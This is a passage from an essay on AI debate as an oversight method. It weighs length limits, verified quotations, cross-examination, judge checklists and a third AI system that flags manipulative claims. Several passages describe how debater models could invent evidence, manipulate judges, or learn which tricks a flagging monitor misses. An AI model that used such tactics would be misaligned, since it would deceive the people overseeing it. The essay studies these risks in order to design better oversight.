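Length limits reduce the advantage of saying more, but they also restrict sound explanations. In DeepMind's training experiment, they left the critic too little room to explain subtle errors. Limiting the number of claims instead of words would leave more room, but someone would have to decide what counts as one claim.

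Verified quotations protect the judge from invented evidence. In one of the supersonic debates, which had none, one debater cited Concorde, which had carried paying passengers from 1976, as proof that the United States had restricted a real market. The other, writing at the same time, argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who had never heard of Concorde had only one debater's word against the other's, and a quotation from an encyclopaedia would have settled the matter. Verified quotations don't help with claims that the documents don't cover, and they don't stop debaters from quoting selectively.

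Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity. It takes extra turns, and it could hurt an honest debater who is unsure of a detail and answers differently when asked twice.

Carro and colleagues addressed a related problem with a blunter rule, which required each debater to argue from one general belief throughout, such as that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed. They worried that a model assigned the false statement might otherwise drift towards its opponent's position and merely word it differently. The rule keeps the disagreement clear, but it also prevents a debater from conceding true parts of the opponent's case.

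### Aids for the judge

A judge who wants to be fair may not know what to do differently. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston told people to ask themselves whether they would have reached the same evaluation if the evidence had pointed the other way. This corrected their judgments more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did. The neighbour deciding the repair bill could ask whether she would have accepted the garage's telephone log as proof if it had helped the customer.

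Asking judges to imagine that the evidence supported the other side can reveal a double standard, so it is best suited to motivated reasoning. It does little for ignorance, because a judge who cannot follow a lecture on brake calipers will not understand it better by imagining that it supported the other side. It is unclear how much the instruction would add in a debate, where the judge has already heard an opposing case.

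Checklists are meant to keep the judge's attention on what matters. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich recommended them for courtroom judges in 2007, and Liu and colleagues mention them as a possible remedy, along with explicit decision criteria and training. The neighbour's list might have three items: what the quote promised, whether anybody asked permission, and what evidence there is of a call. The lecture on calipers doesn't bear on any of them, so she would have no item to record it under.

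That works because she knows which questions decide the dispute. On an unfamiliar subject, she might need an expert to write the list, or the debaters might argue about what belongs on it. Debaters in training would also learn to present irrelevant points as answers to the listed questions. Written criteria do not make judges' errors independent, either. Rao and Callison-Burch gave all the models they tested the same criteria, and wherever the models graded on a scale, they agreed with one another more than with the human graders.

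Simple warnings have a mixed record. Mock jurors distorted evidence despite a video warning them against hasty opinions, and a model judge told to be distrustful sometimes reported a bug that didn't exist. Laddha and colleagues found that instructions to be strict, lenient or especially logical changed the best judges' accuracy by no more than about half a percentage point. But those judges had the correct answer for comparison, which left little room for their attitude to affect their accuracy.

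### Flagging manipulation

Warning the judge about a specific claim might be more useful than giving a general warning. In the usual form of this proposal, a third AI system reads each claim before the judge does and estimates how likely it is to exploit a known bias. If the risk is high enough, the system withholds the claim or shows it with a warning. Unlike the opponent, this system would not gain from a false accusation, as long as its reward did not depend on who won.

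False alarms would still be common if most claims were honest. Suppose that 10 of every 100 claims are manipulative, and that the system flags 8 of those 10 but also 9 of the 90 honest ones. Then 9 of its 17 flags are wrong. These mistakes might not fall evenly on the two sides, because an honest debater who needs technical vocabulary could attract more flags than a dishonest one with a simple, false story.

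Correctly flagging a trick can also mislead the judge if she then discounts the debater's other arguments because of it. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, judges who recognised the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit.

Debaters would also have reason to argue about the flags. If the rules let them reply, they would use part of their limited space to contest whether a phrase was manipulative, and the judge would have a second dispute to settle. If they could not reply, the third system's errors about their honesty would go unchallenged. Debaters in training might exploit the system by learning which manipulations it missed, or how to provoke their opponents into wording that it flagged.

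The difficulty is worse if a debater could manipulate the judge so thoroughly that she should stop reading. Suppose either debater can ask her to stop, and whoever asks then wins one time in five. A skilled manipulator would still win four times in five by provoking the opponent into asking. If asking instead gave an even chance of winning, any debater who was losing would do it.

A flag is easier to trust if the judge can check the reason for it. The neighbour can check "nobody offered to replace the whole braking system for £4,000" against the quote, but she would have to take "this speaker is using an anchor" on trust. A third system could also help, without accusing anyone, by restating each speech in plain words. If the judge found the speech convincing but the plain version weak, she would have reason to think the wording had swayed her. Restatement would probably work best against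 jargon. It wouldn't remove a false choice between two explanations, and the system might leave out a technical detail that the answer depends on.
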